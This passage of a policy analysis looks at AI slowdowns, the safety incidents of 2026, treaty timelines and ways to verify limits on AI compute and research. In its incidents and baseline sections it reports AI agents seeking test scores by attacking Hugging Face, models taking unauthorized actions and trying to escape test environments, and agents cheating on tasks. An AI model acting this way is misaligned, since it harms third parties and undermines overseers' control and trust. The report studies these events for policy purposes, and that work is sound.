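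### The case for buying a few years

In his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith gives the general argument for extra time. At each stage, developers have to learn how to make the next generation of AI safe before they build it. If they can't learn quickly enough, they have to slow down or accept the risk of losing control. Some opponents of a slowdown admit that developers might not learn quickly enough, and Carlsmith thinks their position amounts to "then our plan is to die" in those cases.

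He recognizes that delay has drawbacks. He discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that people alive today would benefit from a slowdown of a few years at most, because safe superintelligence could greatly extend their lives and some of them will die while they wait. In this argument, how fast the risk falls matters more than how large it is, so even a 99% risk would be no reason to wait if waiting did not reduce it.

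Carlsmith turns this into a test for each additional year. The year is worth waiting for if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than the background risks during that year. About 0.75% of people die every year, and he assumes a 0.1% annual chance that something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation's future. The threshold is therefore between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He expects the first few years to pass this test easily, because researchers would start with the easiest problems, but he is less sure about decades.

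How much time they need also depends on what they plan to do with it. Carlsmith would rely mainly on AI systems to do alignment research, since human researchers are scarce and slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would use a pause to make people intelligent enough to solve the problem. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade. He also favors safety standards that apply at every new level of capability and let developers proceed once they meet them, rather than a single long pause followed by an unrestricted race.

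Amodei expects an extra year or two to help now, although he saw little point in a pause in 2023. He writes that research on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The investigations of 2026 support him, because they showed how hundreds of agents behave together, which nobody could have learned from a 2023 chatbot.

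His waiting period would provide only part of that year or two. Lifland estimates that the recommended wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's own 14-day wait inadequate. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of models will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, the waits would total 12 weeks. Amodei's broader proposal to moderate progress across the industry would therefore have to provide most of the time he wants.

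### Time that goes to waste

A company could spend a slowdown improving its products or doing safety work that proves useless for later models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the outlook depends on how hard the safety problem is. If safety mainly takes excellent operations and people who care about it, he thinks Anthropic could manage it. A year would then be very useful. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks things look grim for everyone, and a year of better operations would not be enough.

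Researchers may also need stronger models before they can do the most useful work. Amodei's comparison with bacteria raises this problem for his own plan. If researchers could have learned little about the models of 2026 by studying those of 2023, they may learn little about superintelligence by studying today's. Amodei answers that today's models already have serious faults that researchers can study directly, which is a good reason to expect more from a slowdown now than in 2023. His answer doesn't address faults that have yet to appear, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

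A later pause would give researchers better models to study and better AI assistants. If safety work went twice as fast with the next generation of models, six months of work then would achieve as much as a year of work now. But someone would first have to train and use those models without causing a disaster. Carlsmith's repeated standards are a reasonable compromise, because they allow some safety work at every level and don't require anyone to guess the best moment for a single pause.

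### Pauses in Gan's model

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts the benefit of safety research into a mathematical model. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, which lasts 18 months if the leading country goes at full speed. At any moment

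hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × rate of advance] × e^(−S)

The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use. The term with k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows, and it increases with the rate of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. During a pause, the rate of progress is zero, so the training danger disappears. The danger from existing models remains, but it falls as S grows.

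Gan assumes that a year of ordinary safety research adds about 1.03 to S. This reduces every later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been, since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36. Two years would reduce it to about 13%.

The figure of 0.36 comes from a forecast, not from measurements of safety research. The AI Futures Project guessed that going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and that a system of safety cases would cut this to about 40%. Gan chose the growth rate of S so that a year's pause would have the same effect. A probability P corresponds to a total hazard H through P = 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to 1.39 and 40% to 0.51. Multiplying 1.39 by 0.36 gives about 0.49, and using existing models during the pause adds about 0.02, for a total of 0.51. Gan therefore assumed that a year of safety research works, so the model can show what follows from that assumption but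 is not evidence for it.

The following results include a second country that is six months behind the first and whose safety knowledge grows half as fast. They give the chance that either country causes a catastrophe.

| What the countries do | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Both programmes run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
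| Leader does not pause, but raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute | 57% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27% | — |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

In the first column of results, a year that the leader wastes reduces the risk by only 9 points. Five times as much safety research with no pause reduces it by 23 points, and a pause with safety research reduces it by 51. On these assumptions, more time does little to reduce the risk unless somebody uses it for safety.

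Gan also assumes that compute is a poor substitute for time, with half of safety learning needing no dedicated compute and the other half growing with the square root of safety's share of compute. Quadrupling that share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. A country that devoted all its compute to safety would learn about 2.7 times as fast as usual, so a normal year's learning would still take more than four months.

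The comparison between pausing and continuing assumes that improving models make capability research ten times as productive over the period but make safety research no more productive. People who expect AI to do most alignment research would reject the second part of that assumption. If stronger models accelerated safety work too, a pause would have less of an advantage over continuing.

Each additional year of a mutual pause reduces the risk by less. Extending the pause from 36 to 48 months lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points, from 2.3% to 1.5%. By Carlsmith's test, that fourth year is clearly worthwhile for civilisation but about break-even for people alive today. If progress were slower, so that going from F = 0 to F = 1 took 36 months at full speed, a 24-month pause would leave a risk of 26% instead of 7%.

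The first column of results assumes that whichever country finishes first also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. The second column omits that assumption and is much less encouraging. A 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, against 99% for a race, because the follower still completes a programme with weaker safety. If sharing knowledge made the follower's safety knowledge grow as fast as the leader's normally does, the risk after the leader's 12-month pause would be 62% instead of 94%.

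Slowing down at the wrong moment can increase the risk. Gan tests a rule that makes the leader do its research with older models, much like Amodei's waiting period. Without a rival, the rule reduces the risk from 75% to 68%. With a rival racing, it raises the risk from 80% to 87%, because the leader slows down most near the end, which lets the rival draw close while both have very dangerous systems. This is a reason to worry about strict limits that bind only one country, though the size of the effect depends on Gan's inputs. The figures for mutual pauses also assume that neither country cheats, which Gan treats separately.

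### The incidents of 2026

METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity test. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. According to Nolan, Redwood Research, which OpenAI also brought in, likewise described the fault as score-seeking rather than a longer-term scheme.

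OpenAI was testing agents it could not contain. With more time, its engineers might have strengthened the isolation, and its researchers might have noticed the score-seeking earlier. But a single incident can't show that they would have used the time this way, or that haste caused the failure.

Anthropic's incidents suggest that ordinary mistakes were also to blame. In the four cases it disclosed by September, the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and connected them to the real internet. A routine check might have caught this without any slowdown. One case dated from January, months before the summer acceleration that worried Amodei. In the British test, the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice. It learned from the failure and has since changed that practice, but the failure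 had already affected outsiders.

The companies' response gives some evidence of what a few weeks can achieve. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, although the company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. Anthropic also built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

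These controls are useful, and they suggest that companies could put extra time to use. But the pause was not the only reason for them, because Anthropic had started moving engineers to security in April. It is also unclear how well the new controls work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Training a model not to attempt an escape is also a separate problem from blocking its attempts.

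### Models that are safe because they are limited

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report provides better evidence that time matters. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

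Limited capability protects people only until somebody builds a more capable model. After that, protection depends on safeguards and alignment, which the review suggests were not yet ready. The review does not show how soon Anthropic will need them or whether more time would be enough to build them. It was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

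The July models may already have been more capable than Anthropic thought. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. A threshold gives little warning if a company and its evaluator can't agree whether a model has crossed it.

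Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe it is safe to release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. These employees know the models better than outsiders do, but "many" could mean almost any number, and their doubts don't show whether the companies moved too fast or would have had the same problem at a slower pace. They are also divided between those who think the problem is fixable and those who want training to stop.

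In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Without a plan, any estimate of the time needed is very uncertain, including Amodei's estimate of a year or two. The lack of a plan is still a reason to want more time, because people need time to find one as well as to carry it out.

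### What would settle the dispute

Experiments could at least show whether safety research is limited more by time or by labour. A developer could give a model a hidden fault and ask several separate teams to find and fix it, giving some teams more people, some more AI agents and others more weeks. If doubling the labour halved the time, companies could buy much of the progress they need. If the extra labour hardly helped, the case for a slowdown would be stronger. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of AI would test the assumption in Gan's model that stronger AI does not speed up safety work.

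Anthropic's current training delay offers a less controlled test. The delay will last at least six weeks, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), and Amodei has said he may extend it if safety and security have not improved enough by January. Outside evaluators could run the same secret tests at the start and end of the delay and publish the difference. They would also need to know how many staff had moved to safety work in the meantime.

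Better measurements would also help in choosing what kind of slowdown to have. CyberScoop reports that Amodei prefers holding models back until their safeguards improve, because that gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Lifland prefers to limit the compute companies use for AI research. He thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, but expects contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is immature. METR encountered this problem inside Anthropic, where much of the evidence it saw about the acceleration of AI research had several plausible interpretations. Until evaluators agree on what the evidence means, a limit on compute will be easier to apply than a rule that depends on proof of safety.

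Results from today's models would still settle only part of the dispute. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems too dangerous to test. If they are right, nobody can safely run the decisive experiment, and people will have to judge how far results from weaker models apply.

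## Whether an agreement can be negotiated and verified before advanced systems arrive

Even if extra time would help, governments may not be able to arrange it soon enough. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued ahead of the September summit between Trump and Xi that AI control is short of time rather than chips, energy or money, and that the two countries could create some of that time together. But talks and inspections also take time, and governments would have to negotiate an agreement and prepare to check it before AI companies built the systems it was meant to control.

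### How soon advanced AI may arrive

AI companies automated much more of their own research during 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. People still supervised the work, so the company could not have done the same work with a quarter fewer researchers.

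Projecting a date from two figures is hard. If the share of work Claude leads kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% around February 2028. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. On such a curve, the odds (the share Claude leads divided by the share it does not) grow by the same factor every six months. They rose from about 0.01 to 0.35, a factor of 35. Another 35-fold rise would take them to about 12, so Claude would lead 92% of the work by February 2027. Both dates will be too early if the remaining work is the hardest to automate.

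Experts disagree by much more than a year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert.

| Source of the date | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | More than 50% likely before 2029 |
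| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% likely before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median estimate of 2040 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a company goal |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Smarter-than-human AI | Within 1 to 10 years |

Kokotajlo also expects superintelligence in 2027. Even so, Patel reports that the two agreed more than he had expected. Both thought that a 20% chance was high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a global treaty.

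Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

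This is a good reason to take the early dates seriously, though perhaps not dates as early as company leaders suggest. But a model can do very well on a mathematics test and still be bad at choosing which experiment to run next, so high test scores arriving sooner than expected don't mean that automated research will arrive equally early.

### How long treaties have taken

Some treaties have taken eight times as long as others. The times in the table below are measured from the first formal negotiations, or from the first American draft for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Diplomats had usually discussed the subject for years before that.

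| Treaty | Start of talks | Signature | Entry into force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 4 years 11 months |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12 years 5 months |
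| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years 1 month |

The Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Negotiators moved quickly because governments had already signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985, and because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs. They also began with a partial limit. The original text required industrialised countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely. Advanced AI chips come from an even smaller group of companies, which should help negotiators reach an AI agreement. But governments may expect advanced AI to give them a military advantage, which none expected from CFCs.

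American, British and Soviet negotiators argued for years over a nuclear test ban, largely about how many inspections each side would allow to check for underground tests. In July 1963 they met in Moscow, left underground tests out, and agreed on the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days. Each country could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water with its own instruments, so nobody had to admit inspectors. But underground testing continued for decades. An equally quick AI agreement might have to leave out whatever the two sides cannot see from outside, which includes most research.

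When the Non-Proliferation Treaty was negotiated, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from other countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to carry out inspections. The United States and China might similarly find it easier to agree to keep frontier AI chips away from others than to limit themselves.

START I and the Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer partly because they relied on intrusive inspections. START I covered thousands of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet side stayed away from the talks for more than a year in the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing, and its successor states had to settle which of them would inherit its obligations. The Chemical Weapons Convention applied to private chemical factories as well as armies and needed 65 countries to ratify it. An AI agreement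 would also cover private companies and would have to protect their trade secrets.

Governments can act faster without a treaty. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar Soviet steps eight days later. Neither side had a formal way to check that the other kept its promises. This worked fairly well for weapons that both sides were happy to give up, but it is a less promising model for AI, which both sides want.

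### Talks between the United States and China

Negotiations on limiting frontier AI have not started, but the US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss its risks. After the September summit in Washington, they agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Their official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The American one uses the term "Super Intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

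In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work.

Analysts disagree about how ambitious the dialogue should be. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, wants it to lead to agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The industry analyst Paul Triolo does not expect arms control and would use the talks to set up a way to manage crises. Triolo's goal is much easier to reach in a year, but it would not slow AI, so researchers would get no more time to build controls.

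Disagreement over who would gain from a deal is an obstacle to McGuire's goal. Friedman thinks Washington is likely to reject Plan A because it would let Chinese companies catch up, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. He is right that better verification cannot produce a deal if one side finds the terms unacceptable, but without inspectors neither side could safely accept even generous terms.

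Governments could save time by preparing a text before they are ready to sign it. The MIRI draft is one such text, written outside government. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on the technical work.

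Leaders could then settle the remaining disputes in a short, intensive meeting. In 1978, Egypt and Israel agreed on a framework for peace after 13 days at Camp David, and in 1995, negotiators in Dayton, Ohio, took 21 days to agree on terms to end the war in Bosnia. In both cases, the United States pressed the parties to agree, but no outside power could put similar pressure on Washington and Beijing. Such a meeting would also work best if experts had already written the inspection procedures and the leaders only had to choose the numbers, such as the limit on training.

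### Counting the chips and inspecting data centres

Most verification plans start with computing power because developers cannot build frontier AI without it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two approaches: controlling where chips go and changing how manufacturers design them.

Inspectors would probably start with the few factories that make advanced chips. The manufacturers and designers would hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would add up the chips, subtract the ones that data centres had declared and investigate the difference. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests using satellite images and electricity data as a further check.

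A large data centre can be detected from its electricity use, but a small one can't. An H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them draws about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, while 16 of them draw about 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply.

Next, inspectors would visit the declared sites, compare serial numbers with the sales records and install cameras and seals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from June 2025, explains that physical inspections could start immediately if governments let inspectors in.

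Chips could also report their own location. A server in a known place would send the chip a random message, and the chip would sign it with a secret key and send it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than ct/2, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would save many visits, but only if nobody could extract the key and put it in another device.

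Plan A estimates that governments would miss 1.5% of chips. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, the missed chips would be equivalent to 150,000. Running at half their top speed, they could together reach the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than four hours. But they would need about 210 megawatts, which would make them hard to hide in one place, and chips spread across many small sites are much harder to use for a single training run.

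### Checking what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one, which is called inference. The MIRI draft allows inference on existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish inference from training.

An agreement could limit the connections between racks of chips. Racks that train a large model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, whereas a rack doing inference mostly receives requests and sends back text. If inspectors allowed each rack 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one update to a model with a trillion weights, assuming one byte per weight. Ordinary training involves many thousands of updates. Some training methods use smaller and less frequent exchanges, but it is unclear how well they would work for a frontier model under such a tight limit.

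Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the work:

1. A device on the network cable records everything that enters and leaves a rack.
2. The owner of the data centre states which approved model produced each answer and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of the records, so that nobody can alter them later.
3. Inspectors choose some of the answers at random.
4. A separate computer runs the approved model on the same inputs. If it produces a different answer, the inspectors investigate.

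They would need to repeat only a small share of the computations. If they check a share f of all computations, and the owner has slipped in n forbidden ones that would fail the check, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Checking one computation in a thousand would give them a 63% chance of catching an owner who ran 1,000 forbidden computations and a 99.3% chance if the owner ran 5,000.

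The practical problems are harder than the mathematics. The computer that repeats the work handles secret weights and customers' messages, so the owner will worry about leaks if the inspectors supply it, and the inspectors will worry about tampering if the owner does. Engineers also have to make the software give exactly the same result each time. Inspectors might want to erase each rack's memory regularly to keep the results of secret training from building up there, but an early test of this took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Reinforcement learning is another difficulty, because a model practising on millions of problems is doing inference, even though its developer will use the answers for training.

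Company records would be available sooner. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every computing job, including who ran it, on which model and for what purpose, and then publish the share of its compute it uses to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, this share falls from 66% without pacing to 20% with it. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to disguise their research as something else. They think the error could be about 6% with stricter auditing. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, nearly a third more.

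### How long the equipment would take to build

In July 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". One of its schemes involves designing special-purpose hardware and installing it in the data centres. The conclusion is more encouraging because the study deliberately made pessimistic technical and political assumptions.

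The estimate that Plan A's verification technology could be ready in one to two years comes from Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, where he describes the plan's supplement on verification. He mentions it in passing and does not say how much of the time is for design, testing or manufacturing. He had recently recommended grants to organisations building the technology, so he knows the field but may be inclined to favour it. The estimate does not include the time needed to install the technology in data centres around the world. Larsen and his co-authors put the agreement between the United States and China in 2029, so engineers who started in earnest in 2027 would have two years.

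That work has begun on a small scale. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) reports on a small group of engineers developing technology that could make a slowdown possible. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a test site where engineers have fitted monitoring devices to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team of attackers tries to defeat the devices, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This is a good way to find weaknesses before a foreign intelligence service does, but each failure requires another round of design.

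As of December, the verification tools were not ready to deploy. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), the blogger David (in Somerville) concludes that a treaty pausing training would, if adopted today, probably require governments to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. On this view, governments could already verify a pause, but few would accept the measures needed.

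An AI Frontiers article argues that the United States and China could verify an agreement far more cheaply through what it calls whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, where they could read internal messages, code and computing records but not change anything. They could also question employees and use AI to search the records for violations. Most AI companies already monitor their staff and computers closely, so inspectors would need little new equipment. The article compares this to the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads on each other's bases.

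Companies could object that whole-lab inspection would reveal their secrets to a rival government. AI Frontiers replies that those secrets are already easy to steal. That may be true of many of them, but companies would not necessarily hand over the rest. Anthropic already limits what METR, a friendly American nonprofit, can publish, and it would surely object more strongly to Chinese government inspectors. So although whole-lab inspection is the quickest method to set up, it may be the hardest to negotiate.

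### Why research is harder to check than hardware

A government that located every large data centre could still miss the research that makes AI more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how inspectors might enforce a ban on such research, like the one in the MIRI draft. Scher is also the first author of that draft.

The main difficulty is that researchers often need very little computing power to develop new ideas. Scher cites Peter Barnett's finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ operations. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Clusters and experiments that small would also fall below the MIRI draft's thresholds for monitoring or approval.

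Inspectors have two advantages. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are worth using. Also, few people have the skills for this work. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut the worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

He lists 28 methods that might help, including a few that would prevent violations rather than detect them. Governments could use some of the methods much sooner than others.

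| Method | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | Researchers report secret projects anonymously, in return for rewards or asylum | Easy to start now |
| Interviews and intelligence gathering | Officials question researchers and watch for suspicious hiring or chip rentals | Easy to start now |
| Signed statements | Several employees from different divisions certify that no banned research is under way | Easy to start now, but weak against a skilled cheat |
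| Automated code review | An AI system reads a company's code and reports only possible violations | Similar tools exist for finding bugs, but inspectors would need proof that nobody had bypassed the review |
| Review of large training runs | Inspectors check whether the code uses methods that nobody has declared | Possible only on monitored chips |
| Monitoring of AI models at work | Software looks for models that are doing banned research | Companies have similar filters, but proving that they cover everything is difficult |
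| Monitoring of chip activity | Software recognises experiments from their use of power and memory | Needs substantial research |

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best way to find secret projects. The American financial regulator offers a model for rewards. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A scientist in an authoritarian country would take a much greater risk than an American banker, so Scher suggests asylum for the whole family.

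Reviewing large training runs is a clever way to detect algorithms developed in small experiments. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on eight chips, but to get the full benefit it would want to train a large model, and most large clusters would be under inspection. Inspectors there would see a method they did not recognise. The team could avoid this only by using a large secret data centre, which Scher regards as the hardest problem of all.

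Automating AI research would make an agreement harder to verify. At present, a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, who may talk to a journalist or defect. Once AI models can do the research, it needs only chips. Governments can monitor AI systems more closely than humans without violating anyone's rights, but people can copy a model and run it in secret. Whistleblowing and interviews, the methods that are ready now, would therefore lose much of their value just as AI research became faster.

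This gives governments an earlier deadline than the arrival of superintelligence. If they agree before AI can do most AI research, human experts remain a weak point in any secret project, but if they wait, they may have to find nearly every chip. Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be and thinks some of the methods need urgent research to be ready soon.

### What can start before a treaty

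Governments can take smaller steps before they agree on a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline and had it working by the end of August. In 1989, more than three years before countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, the two governments agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons and try out inspections. Such trials let officials find problems while mistakes still have minor consequences.

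The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September is the AI version of the hotline. If Chinese AI agents broke into an American company, the two governments could at least find out quickly whether anyone had ordered it. But they wouldn't learn from the channel how fast the other side is developing AI.

A chip registry would help more with verification. Either country could start one alone by requiring manufacturers and data centres to report where their chips are. It would be most useful if it began early, because a chip is easier to trace when it is first sold than after several resales. Declarations of computing use, such as those Dean and Larsen propose, would let auditors practise on willing companies. None of this requires the two governments to agree about superintelligence.

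Small steps can still cause suspicion. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location checks on exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip. If the United States also used a registry to enforce export controls, Beijing would see the registry as a weapon, and Chinese buyers would have good reason to avoid it. A jointly designed system would take longer to start but would be more likely to become part of a treaty.

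Leaders might also use partial steps as an excuse to stop there, citing a hotline as proof that they had dealt with AI while companies continued as before. The preparation would still shorten any later negotiation. It would be a mistake only if it took diplomats away from serious talks, and no such talks are under way.

### Which dates would leave enough time

Suppose talks on a binding agreement began in January 2027, which is optimistic. If the agreement took as long as each earlier treaty did, it would enter into force on the following dates.

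| If it took as long as | It would be in force by |
|---|---|
| The Montreal Protocol | February 2029 |
| The Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 2031 |
| The Partial Test Ban Treaty | December 2031 |
| START I | June 2039 |
| The Chemical Weapons Convention | February 2044 |

None of these would be in time if Kokotajlo is right about superintelligence in 2027, or if OpenAI meets its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028. Governments could then rely only on a quick political commitment. Even the one-year estimate for new monitoring equipment would leave almost no time to install it, so governments would have to check the commitment with inspectors and satellites or shut data centres down.

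If AI did not surpass human experts until the end of 2029, an agreement that took as long as the Montreal Protocol could be in force several months earlier. If engineers started work at the same time as the diplomats, they would have the monitoring equipment ready between January 2028 and January 2029. The agreement would probably have to be as narrow as the first version of the Protocol, covering large data centres and leaving most research for later.

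An arrival date in the mid-2030s would leave time to negotiate an agreement on the scale of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with several years to correct its mistakes. If advanced systems arrive in 2040, Erdil's median estimate, even a negotiation as slow as START I would finish, but barely in time. But Astral Codex Ten warns that by then dangerous AI might need only the kind of hardware a university owns, which inspectors could not track down.

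These dates depend on when governments start. If they spent 2027 and 2028 on hotlines and dialogues alone, even the Montreal timetable would end in February 2031. If they used those two years to finish the monitoring equipment and draft the inspection rules, they could negotiate the remaining terms much faster, as the Moscow negotiators did in 1963. The equipment should come first, since finishing it would take one to two years by the most optimistic estimate and a summit cannot speed that up.

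## What a common baseline would contain and what stands in the way

How long an agreement takes depends partly on what it contains. Governments might agree fairly quickly on a short list of tests and reports, but would need much longer to agree on limits to how capable AI may become. Nearly everything they have agreed on so far is of the easier kind.

A common baseline matters because controls take time, so a developer that adopts them falls behind one that doesn't. Suppose two equally advanced companies can each release a new model every six months, but one spends two extra months testing each model. After two years, the careful company will have released three models and its rival four. If both did the extra testing, each would have released three, and neither would have fallen behind the other. Both could still fall behind a third company that skipped the testing, so a baseline has to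 cover every developer close to the lead.

### How uneven practice is

In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 test scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
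| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Differences between companies explain only part of this gap, because the rates for Google's two models differ by a factor of almost eight. A baseline would therefore have to apply to each model a company offers, since the rate for its best model may be a poor guide to the others.

Cheating on a test usually harms nobody, but score-seeking also led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July. OpenAI now has the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios. It may have fixed much of the problem since July, or the scenarios may not capture what went wrong then. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases of cheating in a million tasks if it held for ordinary work, though ordinary tasks probably lead to less cheating than these scenarios do. Twenty-five scenarios are too few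 to judge a model's safety as a whole, but they are enough to show that leading developers are far from a common standard.

### The White House accord

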